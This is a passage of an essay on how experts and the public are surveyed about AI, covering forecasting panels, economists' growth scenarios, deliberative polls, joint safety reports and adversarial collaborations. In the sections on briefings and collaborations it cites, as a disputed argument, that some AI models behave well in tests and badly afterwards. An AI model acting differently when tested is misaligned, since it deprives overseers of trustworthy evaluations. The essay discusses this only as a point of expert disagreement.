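The Forecasting Research Institute has put questions like these to a fixed group, known as LEAP, since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group, which began with 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, answer the same questions, as do about 1,400 members of the public. The surveys are meant to be monthly and run for three years, but by June 2026 the institute had reached only the ninth.

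Experts in the first three surveys spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote out their reasons. Because the same people keep taking the surveys, the institute can track how individuals change their minds, which one-off surveys can't do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as LEAP's main improvement on earlier surveys.

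For a quantity such as the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, each expert gives a best guess, a low figure that the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The median best guess for 2030 was 18% of work hours, and the median low figure was 9%. A wider range between the low and high figures means the expert is less sure, while differences between experts' best guesses show how much they disagree.

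Murphy and colleagues combined the uncertainty within each person's answer and the differences between people into one measure of total variation. Across all the questions that allowed this, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within answers and 51% from differences between people. Surveys that collect only best guesses miss the uncertainty within answers. If everyone guesses about 18% but would not be surprised by 5% or 50%, the main thing the panelists agree on is that they don't know the answer.

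Differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant, even though individuals differed widely. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. So a legislator who invites one economist and one computer scientist to a hearing can't assume that they represent two schools of thought.

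Experts can also make similar forecasts for different reasons. In the fourth survey, which covers AI research and the companies that do it, forecasters often agreed on the direction of change. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some attributed the high value of AI companies and their rush to build data centres to a bubble, and others to AI agents that would soon bring in far more revenue without extra staff. If asked about the years after a stock market crash, the two groups would probably give very different forecasts, which would reveal their disagreement.

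### Forecasting a restriction on an AI release

In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

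In their written reasons, forecasters who expected an early restriction said that Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that AI had already become dangerous enough to prompt one, and they pointed to powers that the EU would gain under its AI Act in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments have less reason to act when companies hold back models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. Since both groups cited voluntary restraint but drew opposite conclusions from it, the institute could turn this into a crux by asking for the forecast twice, once assuming that companies keep withholding dangerous models and once assuming that they stop.

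The result also depends on the definition of "release". On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who counts any government block on a model as a restriction would say the event has happened, but under the institute's definition it has not.

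These experts consider such a decision as likely as not within about four years, which gives companies and legislators a reason to prepare rules for it. But like CFR's question about a binding treaty, this one doesn't measure support.

The same survey asked for some forecasts under different scenarios, including forecasts of catastrophes and cybercrime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses would therefore more than double even with slow progress, and would be about 50% higher still with rapid progress.

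### Five groups and three scenarios

In a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March 2026, Karger and colleagues used scenarios to find out where economists disagree. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Even so, only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, about 3%, finished it, and the researchers removed some of them for not meeting the study's criteria. They gave some economists' answers more weight than others because the respondents were younger and more often European than the people invited.

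Each scenario described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do it today.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of annual growth to 2030, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; taxis drive themselves anywhere a person can drive | 47.4% | 2.6% |
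| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance, yet their median overall forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate of 2.4%. In explaining their forecasts, many noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. The scenarios described only what AI could do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation or social norms might delay its use. An economist who expects governments to hold AI back would forecast lower growth in the rapid scenario. That forecast would count as a view about economic effects, although it is partly a prediction about policy.

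The groups gave similar probabilities to rapid progress, averaging 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public. They differed more about its effects. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, and the median AI expert (the company and policy groups combined) expected 5.3%.

All of them may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In LEAP's fourth survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. When LEAP used the same three scenarios in February 2026, its panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than this study's respondents had, but the two groups' economic forecasts hardly differed. If the pace of AI were the main source of disagreement about the economy, the panel that expected faster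 progress should also have forecast a noticeably different economy.

### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues tested this more formally. They wanted to check a claim by Cunningham, who had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. They used the law of total variance, a standard rule for splitting the spread of a quantity into parts. Let Y be growth in 2030 and S the scenario:

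Var(Y) = E(Var(Y | S)) + Var(E(Y | S))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and E is the average. The vertical bar means "given". On the right, the first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Each term then splits again, by forecaster (F). With M standing for a scenario's average growth rate, E(Y | S), the two lines are:

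E(Var(Y | S)) = E(Var(Y | S, F)) + E(Var(E(Y | S, F) | S))

Var(E(Y | S)) = E(Var(M | F)) + Var(E(M | F))

The table describes the four parts in the same order and gives each one's share of the variance in the economists' forecasts. The last column is for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Part of the variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
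|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Differences between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Differences between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Cunningham's claim implies that the last row should be larger than the second, but it is far smaller. Economists who agree about the chance of rapid progress still differ over how quickly firms will adopt AI and whether new jobs will replace the old ones. They are also very unsure of their own answers, and this uncertainty accounts for about 84% of the variance in growth forecasts, compared with about half in LEAP, probably because the long record of past growth keeps economists' best guesses close together.

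A ratio of 16.1 to 0.3 exaggerates the difference because variance squares every gap. For A and B, the same method gives 2.16 for their dispute about growth under rapid progress and 0.05 for the one about its probability, a ratio of about 40 to 1. The simpler calculation gave 1.5 and 0.4. Taking square roots puts the economists' disagreement back into points of growth, about 0.6 points for effects and less than 0.1 for pace. The disagreement about effects is still clearly larger, but by six or seven times rather than fifty.

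The researchers also merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast. Merging them hides some disagreement about pace, since economists were most divided over the slow scenario. A quarter gave it a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But growth forecasts for the two merged scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so if two economists gave the slow scenario 17% and 60% and agreed on everything else, their overall growth forecasts would differ by about a quarter of a point. Counting this as disagreement about pace would narrow the gap but not close it.

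The two other weaknesses that Karger and colleagues discuss are harder to measure. Each scenario bundled office work with robotics, so two people who assumed "rapid" progress may have pictured different machines. One may also have imagined AI that barely qualified as "rapid" and the other AI far beyond that threshold. In either case, they would seem to disagree about economics when they actually disagreed about AI. The written reasons suggest that most people who departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The sample may also have missed people with the most extreme views of what AI will do, who often take part in public arguments.

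### Six policies, with expected effects and support

The survey also asked about six policies. Respondents estimated how much each would change growth and labour force participation, and said whether the government should adopt it with at most minor changes. Unlike the surveys of AI companies' practices, this one mentioned costs, because each description included the tax that would pay for the policy. Four of the policies would help workers directly:

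| Policy | Economists' median estimate of its effect on participation in 2030 | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers, from a small payroll tax | +0.5 points | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Higher and longer unemployment benefits, from employers' payroll taxes | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult, from a 15% sales tax (VAT) | −2 points | 37.4% | 47.9% |
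| Job guarantee: a federal job at $15 an hour or more for anyone who wants one, from a 0.5% VAT | +1 point | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The other two were a tax on heavy use of electricity for AI and a federal "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI research. Economists expected the "Manhattan Project" to raise growth more than any other policy on the list.

Estimating a policy's effect differs slightly from making a conditional forecast. Asked how many accidents to expect "if the licence becomes law", the professor from the earlier example might give a high number, because governments tend to pass such laws after something has gone wrong. That forecast would make the licence look harmful even if the professor thought it worked. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by telling respondents to judge each policy in isolation and ignore the circumstances that might lead a government to adopt it.

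The economists thought a job guarantee would bring more people into the labour force than retraining would, yet about five times as many of them supported retraining, so expected effects did not determine their support. The public was four times as likely as the economists to support the guarantee, although its forecasts for the economy differed only modestly from the economists'.

Different values may explain just part of the gap between the two groups. Growth and participation are only two of the results that people might care about, and a respondent could oppose the guarantee because of its cost. By the survey's figures, a 0.7% VAT raises about $120 billion a year, so a 0.5% VAT would raise about $86 billion, enough to pay about 2.7 million full-time workers $15 an hour. The extra point of participation that economists predicted is also about 2.7 million people, so the tax would cover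 their wages but not their benefits, or the wages of anyone who left another job to join. Some economists may have rejected the policy as underfunded, which is an empirical objection. Asking both groups how many people would take the jobs, and what they would cost, would show how much of the gap comes from different values.

The groups also differ less on basic income than they seem to from the headline numbers. Among economists, 37.4% supported it, 38.2% opposed it, and the rest were unsure. Among the public, 47.9% supported it and 30.3% opposed it. A legislator could fairly describe economists as divided on the idea rather than hostile to it.

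The most useful question the survey left out is whether respondents would support each policy in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues collected conditional forecasts of the economy, but they asked about policy support only once, without naming a scenario. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make policies such as basic income inevitable, and some economists doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid progress. If two experts who disagree about policy would both choose retraining under slow progress and basic income under rapid progress, their dispute is about the forecast. They could agree today on a law that starts with retraining and adds payments if labor force participation falls below a stated level.

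### What a single probability leaves out

All these methods ask experts to state their views as probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, the person might say 1/3, the share among the sides they have seen. But the evidence guarantees only one star in six sides, and as many as four sides could have one. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, the Belief in a star and the upper figure, 4/6, its Plausibility. The gap between the two reflects ignorance, and it would disappear if the person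 could see every side.

Lohn proposes splitting an expert's view of a catastrophe into three parts that add up to 100%: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe, 75% certain of no catastrophe and 0% ignorant gives a probability of 25%. An expert who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of no catastrophe and 99.6% ignorant gives the same probability. Because the first expert has weighed a lot of evidence and the second has almost none, a legislator might act on the first expert's number but pay for more research after hearing from the second.

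The split can also show that a dispute is about something other than what it seems to be about. In another of Lohn's examples, one group of experts puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. Both could be equally certain that it will happen (0.05%), if the first group has strong reasons to think it won't and the second says it hardly knows anything. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much anyone knows.

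Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers are easy to collect but harder to combine. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, their combined Belief can range from 3% to 32%, depending on how an analyst treats the rest of their uncertainty and which rule the analyst uses. Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice with them. He still thinks the approach is worth using because it describes risks more clearly.

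*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) studies the related problem of scoring a forecaster whose belief is a set of probabilities rather than a single probability. Someone who says the chance of an accident is "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong, so a scoring rule must reward useful answers without pushing honest people to claim more knowledge than they have.

Forecasters have a good reply to part of Lohn's objection. Ezra Karger, the first author of the study of economists, argues in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them, so it is better to write them down. Vague words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy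 that it had "a fair chance", which he took as good odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) describe this case in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and also test precision on 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. When they rounded the forecasts to match common verbal scales, such as the seven levels that American intelligence agencies use, accuracy consistently fell, so the exact figures were not just false precision.

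Forecasters in that tournament predicted elections, economic growth and nuclear tests, and could soon learn whether they had been right. Forecasts of AI catastrophes have no such record. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy is so slow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that such estimates mislead policymakers, because "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". Narayanan also co-authored LEAP, so he presumably objects to forecasts of extinction rather than to forecasting in general.

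Asking for low, middle and high figures, as Karger and colleagues did for growth, accounts for some of the forecasters' ignorance. But the researchers then had to fit a standard curve to each person's three figures, and Lohn complains that such curves impose a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers contradicted one another once the researchers had fitted the curves, and they dropped those answers from the variance calculation. Yes-or-no events are harder still, because there is no low or high figure to ask for. LEAP's 50% chance of a restricted release by 2030 could come from experts who know a lot about how governments decide and find the arguments evenly balanced, or from experts who have little idea and picked the middle. Lohn's two extra questions would take each expert about a minute.

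## Deliberative polls and panels that draft a joint text

In one survey, the public was four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, but the public respondents hadn't heard the economists' reasons. In a deliberative poll, people hear such reasons and then answer again. Experts can also deliberate, but they usually produce a joint text rather than a set of ratings. In both formats, participants can argue with one another directly, and somebody has to write the text they argue about.

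### From the first questionnaire to the last

Meta ran a deliberative poll about AI chatbots over a weekend in October 2023, with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. About a third said yes. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and put the other 1,502 in a control group, whose members would fill in the same two questionnaires without joining the discussions. 1,545 people took part in the discussions, and 1,108 in the control group finished both questionnaires.

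Participants received a briefing, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 policy proposals. They met by video in 166 groups of about ten, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted people who hadn't volunteered to talk, and intervened when someone was uncivil. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. After the weekend, participants filled in the second questionnaire.

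Earlier deliberative polls often found large shifts in average opinion and measurable gains in knowledge, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). They also reduced polarisation on complex policy questions, though not on issues that have become symbols of identity. Most AI policy questions have probably not yet become such symbols.

The weakest part of the Meta forum was its sample. People join YouGov's panels by signing up, whereas America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters, used a random sample of home addresses (*Before You Poll with LLMs*, 2026). Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed ended up deliberating. YouGov weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for an interest in AI. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT, less than a year after its release. Chang and colleagues still consider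 the results generalisable to each country's population, which seems optimistic.

The control group has a similar problem. About 74% of its members finished, compared with 39% of the people invited to deliberate, because filling in a second questionnaire takes much less effort than giving up a weekend. People who give up a weekend may be more willing to change their minds, in which case the comparison would overstate the effect of the discussion.

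### How far opinions moved

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The clearest shift was against letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them:

| Country | Participants, before and after | Control group, before and after | Net shift | Participants opposed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 | 43% → 57% |
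| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 | 49% → 62% |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 | 36% → 47% |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 | 36% → 52% |

The net shift is the participants' change minus the control group's, and it was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. In the US, support also fell, by 0.37 points, in the control group, which had no briefing or discussion. More than a third of the participants' change therefore had some other cause, such as the news or having answered the questions before.

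Without a control group, the organisers would have credited deliberation with many more changes of opinion. American participants' average answers changed significantly on 16 of the 36 items compared with the control group, but only four of those changes remained significant after the researchers subtracted the control group's changes. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 comparisons. Because the control group was smaller, subtracting its changes adds noise, so deliberation may also have caused some of the other 12.

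In three of the four cases, participants moved towards the control group's answer. Their support for letting chatbots use past conversations, if users know about it and can delete them, rose from 6.98 to 7.50, but the control group started at 7.49. Support for citing only peer-reviewed science or major news outlets rose among participants and fell in the control group, and both finished at 6.76. Participants may have learned over the weekend what the people at home already thought. But a group that happens to start low will often rise without deliberation, so only the shift on past conversations is good evidence that deliberation changed Americans' minds.

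The other countries had a greater number of significant net shifts, with seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and 11 in Spain. Germany's largest shift was one point, on whether chatbots should rely mainly on national organisations for information. About half of that shift came from the control group moving the other way.

Even the largest shifts were small next to the differences between countries. Before deliberating, Brazilians rated chatbots that use people's online activity to personalise answers 7.01 on average, and Germans rated them 4.04. The discussions barely changed this gap. Chang and colleagues point out that an unchanged opinion is also a result, since people kept it after hearing the arguments against it.

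### A state law and AI agents

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025, in which 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in the Colorado AI Act. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. The act dealt with algorithms that make decisions about people, not with chatbots. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal duties of companies that build or use such systems. The lab's summary covers the design, and the results are in a separate final report.

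That poll's samples are small enough that it could easily miss real changes of opinion, especially in Colorado. In the Meta forum, which had 393 American participants and 238 controls, a net shift had to reach about half a point to be statistically significant. If answers vary as much in the newer poll, the threshold would be nearly 0.6 points for the national sample and about 1.1 for Colorado, almost as large as the biggest shift in any of Meta's four countries.

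The public was a sensible group to ask because people with a stake in the law had already failed to agree, and randomly chosen citizens have no members or shareholders to answer to. In January 2025, a state task force on the act split into a coalition of public interest groups and a coalition of technology companies, and the two found little common ground, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*.

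Colorado then replaced the act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, with a lighter law centred on disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026). The new law also divides liability between developers and users of AI systems differently, according to a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF (2026). Participants had discussed how the old act divided liability, so their answers on that question apply to a rule that no longer exists.

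In November 2025, the lab also ran a forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, with 503 people from the US and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if, for example, the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that they also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. These summaries give no percentages, and such general wishes would also attract wide support in an ordinary survey. It would be more useful to know how much inconvenience people would accept in return for the approval step.

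Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab have also held forums on AI-powered wearable devices, with 300 people from the US and 250 from India, according to the lab's *AI Wearables*.

### Who decides what counts as balanced

Whoever chooses the proposals limits what participants can agree on. Meta selected the four countries for its 2023 forum, and the agenda was about how chatbots should behave. None of the proposals covered enforcement by a regulator, so participants could demand that companies tell users more, but not that a government fine the companies that don't.

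Stanford's lab uses outside reviewers to guard against bias in the agenda. For the forum on agents, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of them also answered participants' questions as experts, so their view of what is balanced may have shaped both the agenda and the answers. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) wants a citizens' assembly independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the assembly would still need a briefing, and many of the people who know the newest systems best work for the companies that build them.

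Only lay people answer the questions in a deliberative poll, but the briefing can record one kind of expert agreement if people from opposing sides check it. Suppose the professor and the engineer from the earlier example review a briefing on the licence. The engineer wants it to include the argument that some models behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The professor thinks the problem is rare but accepts that the public should hear about it. They still disagree about the licence, but they now agree that the argument matters to it, and how rare the problem is could be a crux.

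Reviewers can accept an argument as fair without accepting it as true, and a reviewer with a deadline may let a weak one through. The briefing's value as evidence of agreement also depends on who reviewed it. If nobody on the engineer's side checked it, its balance is no evidence of what engineers would accept. Organisers could fix this easily by having each side review the draft separately and publishing the changes each one asked for. A legislator would learn more from the sentences that one side wanted to remove than from the final version.

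### Experts who draft instead of voting

Experts who deliberate together usually write a joint text. The largest on AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for it, and its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026.

More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. The full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of representatives nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Governments nominate reviewers but not authors, and the panel gives only technical feedback. The writers have "full discretion" over the content and take up comments "where appropriate".

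Bengio and colleagues don't describe a vote or any way for a reviewer to publish an objection. They include a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of that risk are too unreliable to guide policy, but a reader can't tell which sentences either would endorse.

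The writers handle disputed points partly by choosing wording that experts who disagree can all accept. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically". Someone who expects a plateau and someone who expects dramatic acceleration can both accept that sentence, but a legislator can't tell from it how many experts hold each view. Elsewhere the writers report what a test established and leave the conclusion open, as when they write that several companies released models with extra safeguards after testing "could not rule out" that the models could help novices make biological weapons. Experts who put that danger at 1% and experts who put it at 50% can agree that the tests didn't exclude it.

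Bengio and colleagues also avoid some disputes by making no policy recommendations. The second edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, but it adds forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to show the range of possible outcomes. This is probably the best answer to the problem with the sentence about 2030, because the writers can publish a spread of forecasts without agreeing on one.

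*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The organisers started from existing lists of research proposals, including those in the first *International AI Safety Report* and lists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They revised the draft over several rounds of written and in-person comments to bring out "points of broad consensus". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the draft of the August 2026 update went to all the participants and to a steering committee of 14.

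This group had an easier job because it was agreeing on what to study, not on what governments should do. The organisers also tried to include the topics and terminology that different researchers suggested. This helps make a research agenda complete, but someone who considers a topic unimportant loses nothing by letting it stay on the list. As with the survey ratings, nobody had to choose between items. The document is evidence that these researchers think all its topics are worth studying, but much weaker evidence about which to fund first.

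The two documents are not independent either. Bengio and three of the report's senior advisers, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, sit on the Singapore steering committee, and the committee's text draws on the report. Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body that published a preliminary assessment of the evidence in July. A legislator who sees all three agree is therefore hearing partly from the same people.

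### What a joint text loses and gains

Critics worry that joint drafting reduces the text to whatever nobody objects to. For example, the professor proposes writing that "testing before release would prevent most serious accidents". The engineer objects to "most", then to "would prevent", and they settle on "testing can help reduce risk". A legislator choosing between the filing and the licence would learn more from two ratings of 5 and 1 than from that sentence, which is no help with the choice.

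The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the UN, has faced this criticism. Bommasani, who admires it, concedes that its authors often concentrate on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, where they can agree, and may play down more extreme possibilities. This would be a worse problem for AI, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Saeri and colleagues' panel, for instance, differed most over the probability of catastrophe. A drafting committee would probably write vaguely about that subject.

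The IPCC has rules meant to prevent this. Its authors work towards "reasoned agreement" over repeated meetings instead of voting. When they can't agree, they use fixed phrases that each stand for a range of probabilities, so that "likely" means the same thing in every chapter. They may also describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments from authors or reviewers. Under these rules, a joint text can record disagreement nearly as well as a table of ratings, and it can also give the reasons.

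Supporters of drafting argue that agreed wording also commits people in a way that a rating doesn't. Someone who anonymously ticks "somewhat agree" in 15 seconds can forget about it the next day. The IPCC is again the best evidence. Governments go through its summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. After endorsing the summary, governments are not supposed to reopen its content in climate negotiations, which gives it what Bommasani, citing other researchers, calls "perceived binding force".

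That force comes from having people approve each line that they will later have to act on. Neither AI document has an equivalent step. The *International AI Safety Report* comes with a disclaimer on behalf of everyone involved, and the Singapore document lists its contributors, which isn't the same as their signing each sentence. Both therefore risk bland wording without gaining much commitment. The disclaimer does have an advantage, since the writers can be blunter when no government has to sign.

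Drafting is still better than rating at producing claims that nobody had thought to put on a questionnaire, especially qualified ones. The professor and the engineer might reject both "require a licence" and "require nothing", but could agree to write "require a licence only for models that fail an outside test". The organisers could find out how firmly the group holds such a claim by asking each contributor to rate it privately once the text is final. If 28 of 30 would defend it, the legislator can rely on it, and if only 12 would, it was a compromise. This would take each contributor perhaps an hour.

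### A standing process at NeurIPS

Bommasani thinks the *International AI Safety Report* should keep to summarising evidence, because it already takes many months and more than a hundred people, and forming a consensus is a separate job. He considers the international AI summits too political to build consensus there, and proposes NeurIPS because more AI researchers go there than anywhere else, with over 16,000 attending in person in 2024.

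He suggests three pilots. A working group would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite papers that survey researchers' views or explain why their evidence conflicts. The conference would hold debates on disputed questions and survey attendees before and after. He would begin with technical questions that laws already depend on. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", and researchers haven't agreed on which methods qualify.

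Bommasani expects some colleagues to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and others that AI researchers disagree too much. He answers the first group that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that he would leave out ideological questions. He answers the second that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC, and that people who disagree about the risks can agree on how to measure them. The second reply is more convincing, but climate scientists had decades to reach agreement. An AI model may be obsolete by the time researchers agree on how to test it and publish their work.

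Funding is a more serious difficulty, because NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an obvious interest in the outcome. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Those rules can keep a researcher from judging a close colleague's work, but they are harder to apply when the question is whether to regulate the employers of much of the audience. The professor also probably doesn't go to NeurIPS, and neither do most of the economists, officials and security specialists whose knowledge lawmakers would need to write a licensing law.

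The debates with surveys before and after are the easiest pilot to run, and they come close to a deliberative poll of experts. Bommasani doesn't mention a control group, but the conference could add one by inviting a random half of the registered researchers who volunteer for a debate and sending the other half only the two questionnaires. Results from the Meta forum suggest that much of the apparent change in opinion would appear in both groups. Bommasani intends the pilots to be cheap enough that NeurIPS could run them and still drop the idea if the results show that it should.

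## Adversarial collaborations between experts who disagree

The debates Bommasani proposes for NeurIPS would show whether an audience changes its mind, while in an adversarial collaboration the opponents work out what would change their own minds. If the collaboration goes well, a legislator who had heard only that the experts disagree gets a list of events to watch for, along with how each side expects to react to them.

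### How a collaboration works

Each side begins by summarizing the other's case and revises the summary until the other side accepts it. For example, a professor would have to explain an engineer's view of why some models behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and the engineer would correct any mistakes. This reveals early which disagreements are only about wording and keeps both sides from spending months refuting a position that nobody holds.

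The two sides then look for cruxes. A crux has to be specific enough that both sides will later agree on whether it happened. "Safety tests don't work" is too vague, but "by 2030, a model that passed an outside test causes more than $100 million of damage" would do.

Next, each side forecasts how likely the crux is. Finally, each side forecasts the main question twice, once assuming the crux happens and once assuming it doesn't. Kahneman and Treisman had always found a way to reconcile a bad result with their own theories. Writing down beforehand what the result would mean makes that harder.

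### Why a shared crux needs different predictions

Take two invented forecasters, A and B, who disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe and have found a possible crux:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that the crux happens | 80% | 10% |
| Risk if the crux happens | 24% | 11% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 4% | 1% |

A and B are now 18 points apart. They will be 13 points apart if the crux happens and 3 points apart if it doesn't. To calculate the gap they should expect, someone has to choose a single probability for the crux. At 45%, the midpoint of their two forecasts, it is:

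0.45 × 13 + 0.55 × 3 = 7.5

Using 45% affects the size of the reduction but not its direction. The expected gap is 11 points with A's 80% and 4 points with B's 10%. The gap shrinks because A thought the crux was likely and B thought it was unlikely, so one of them will be surprised and will have to revise their estimate substantially.

Now suppose that A and B give the crux the same probability, p. Call A's forecasts a₁ if the crux happens and a₀ if it doesn't, and B's b₁ and b₀. If A's forecast stays above B's in both cases, the expected gap is:

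p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀) = [p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀] − [p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₀]

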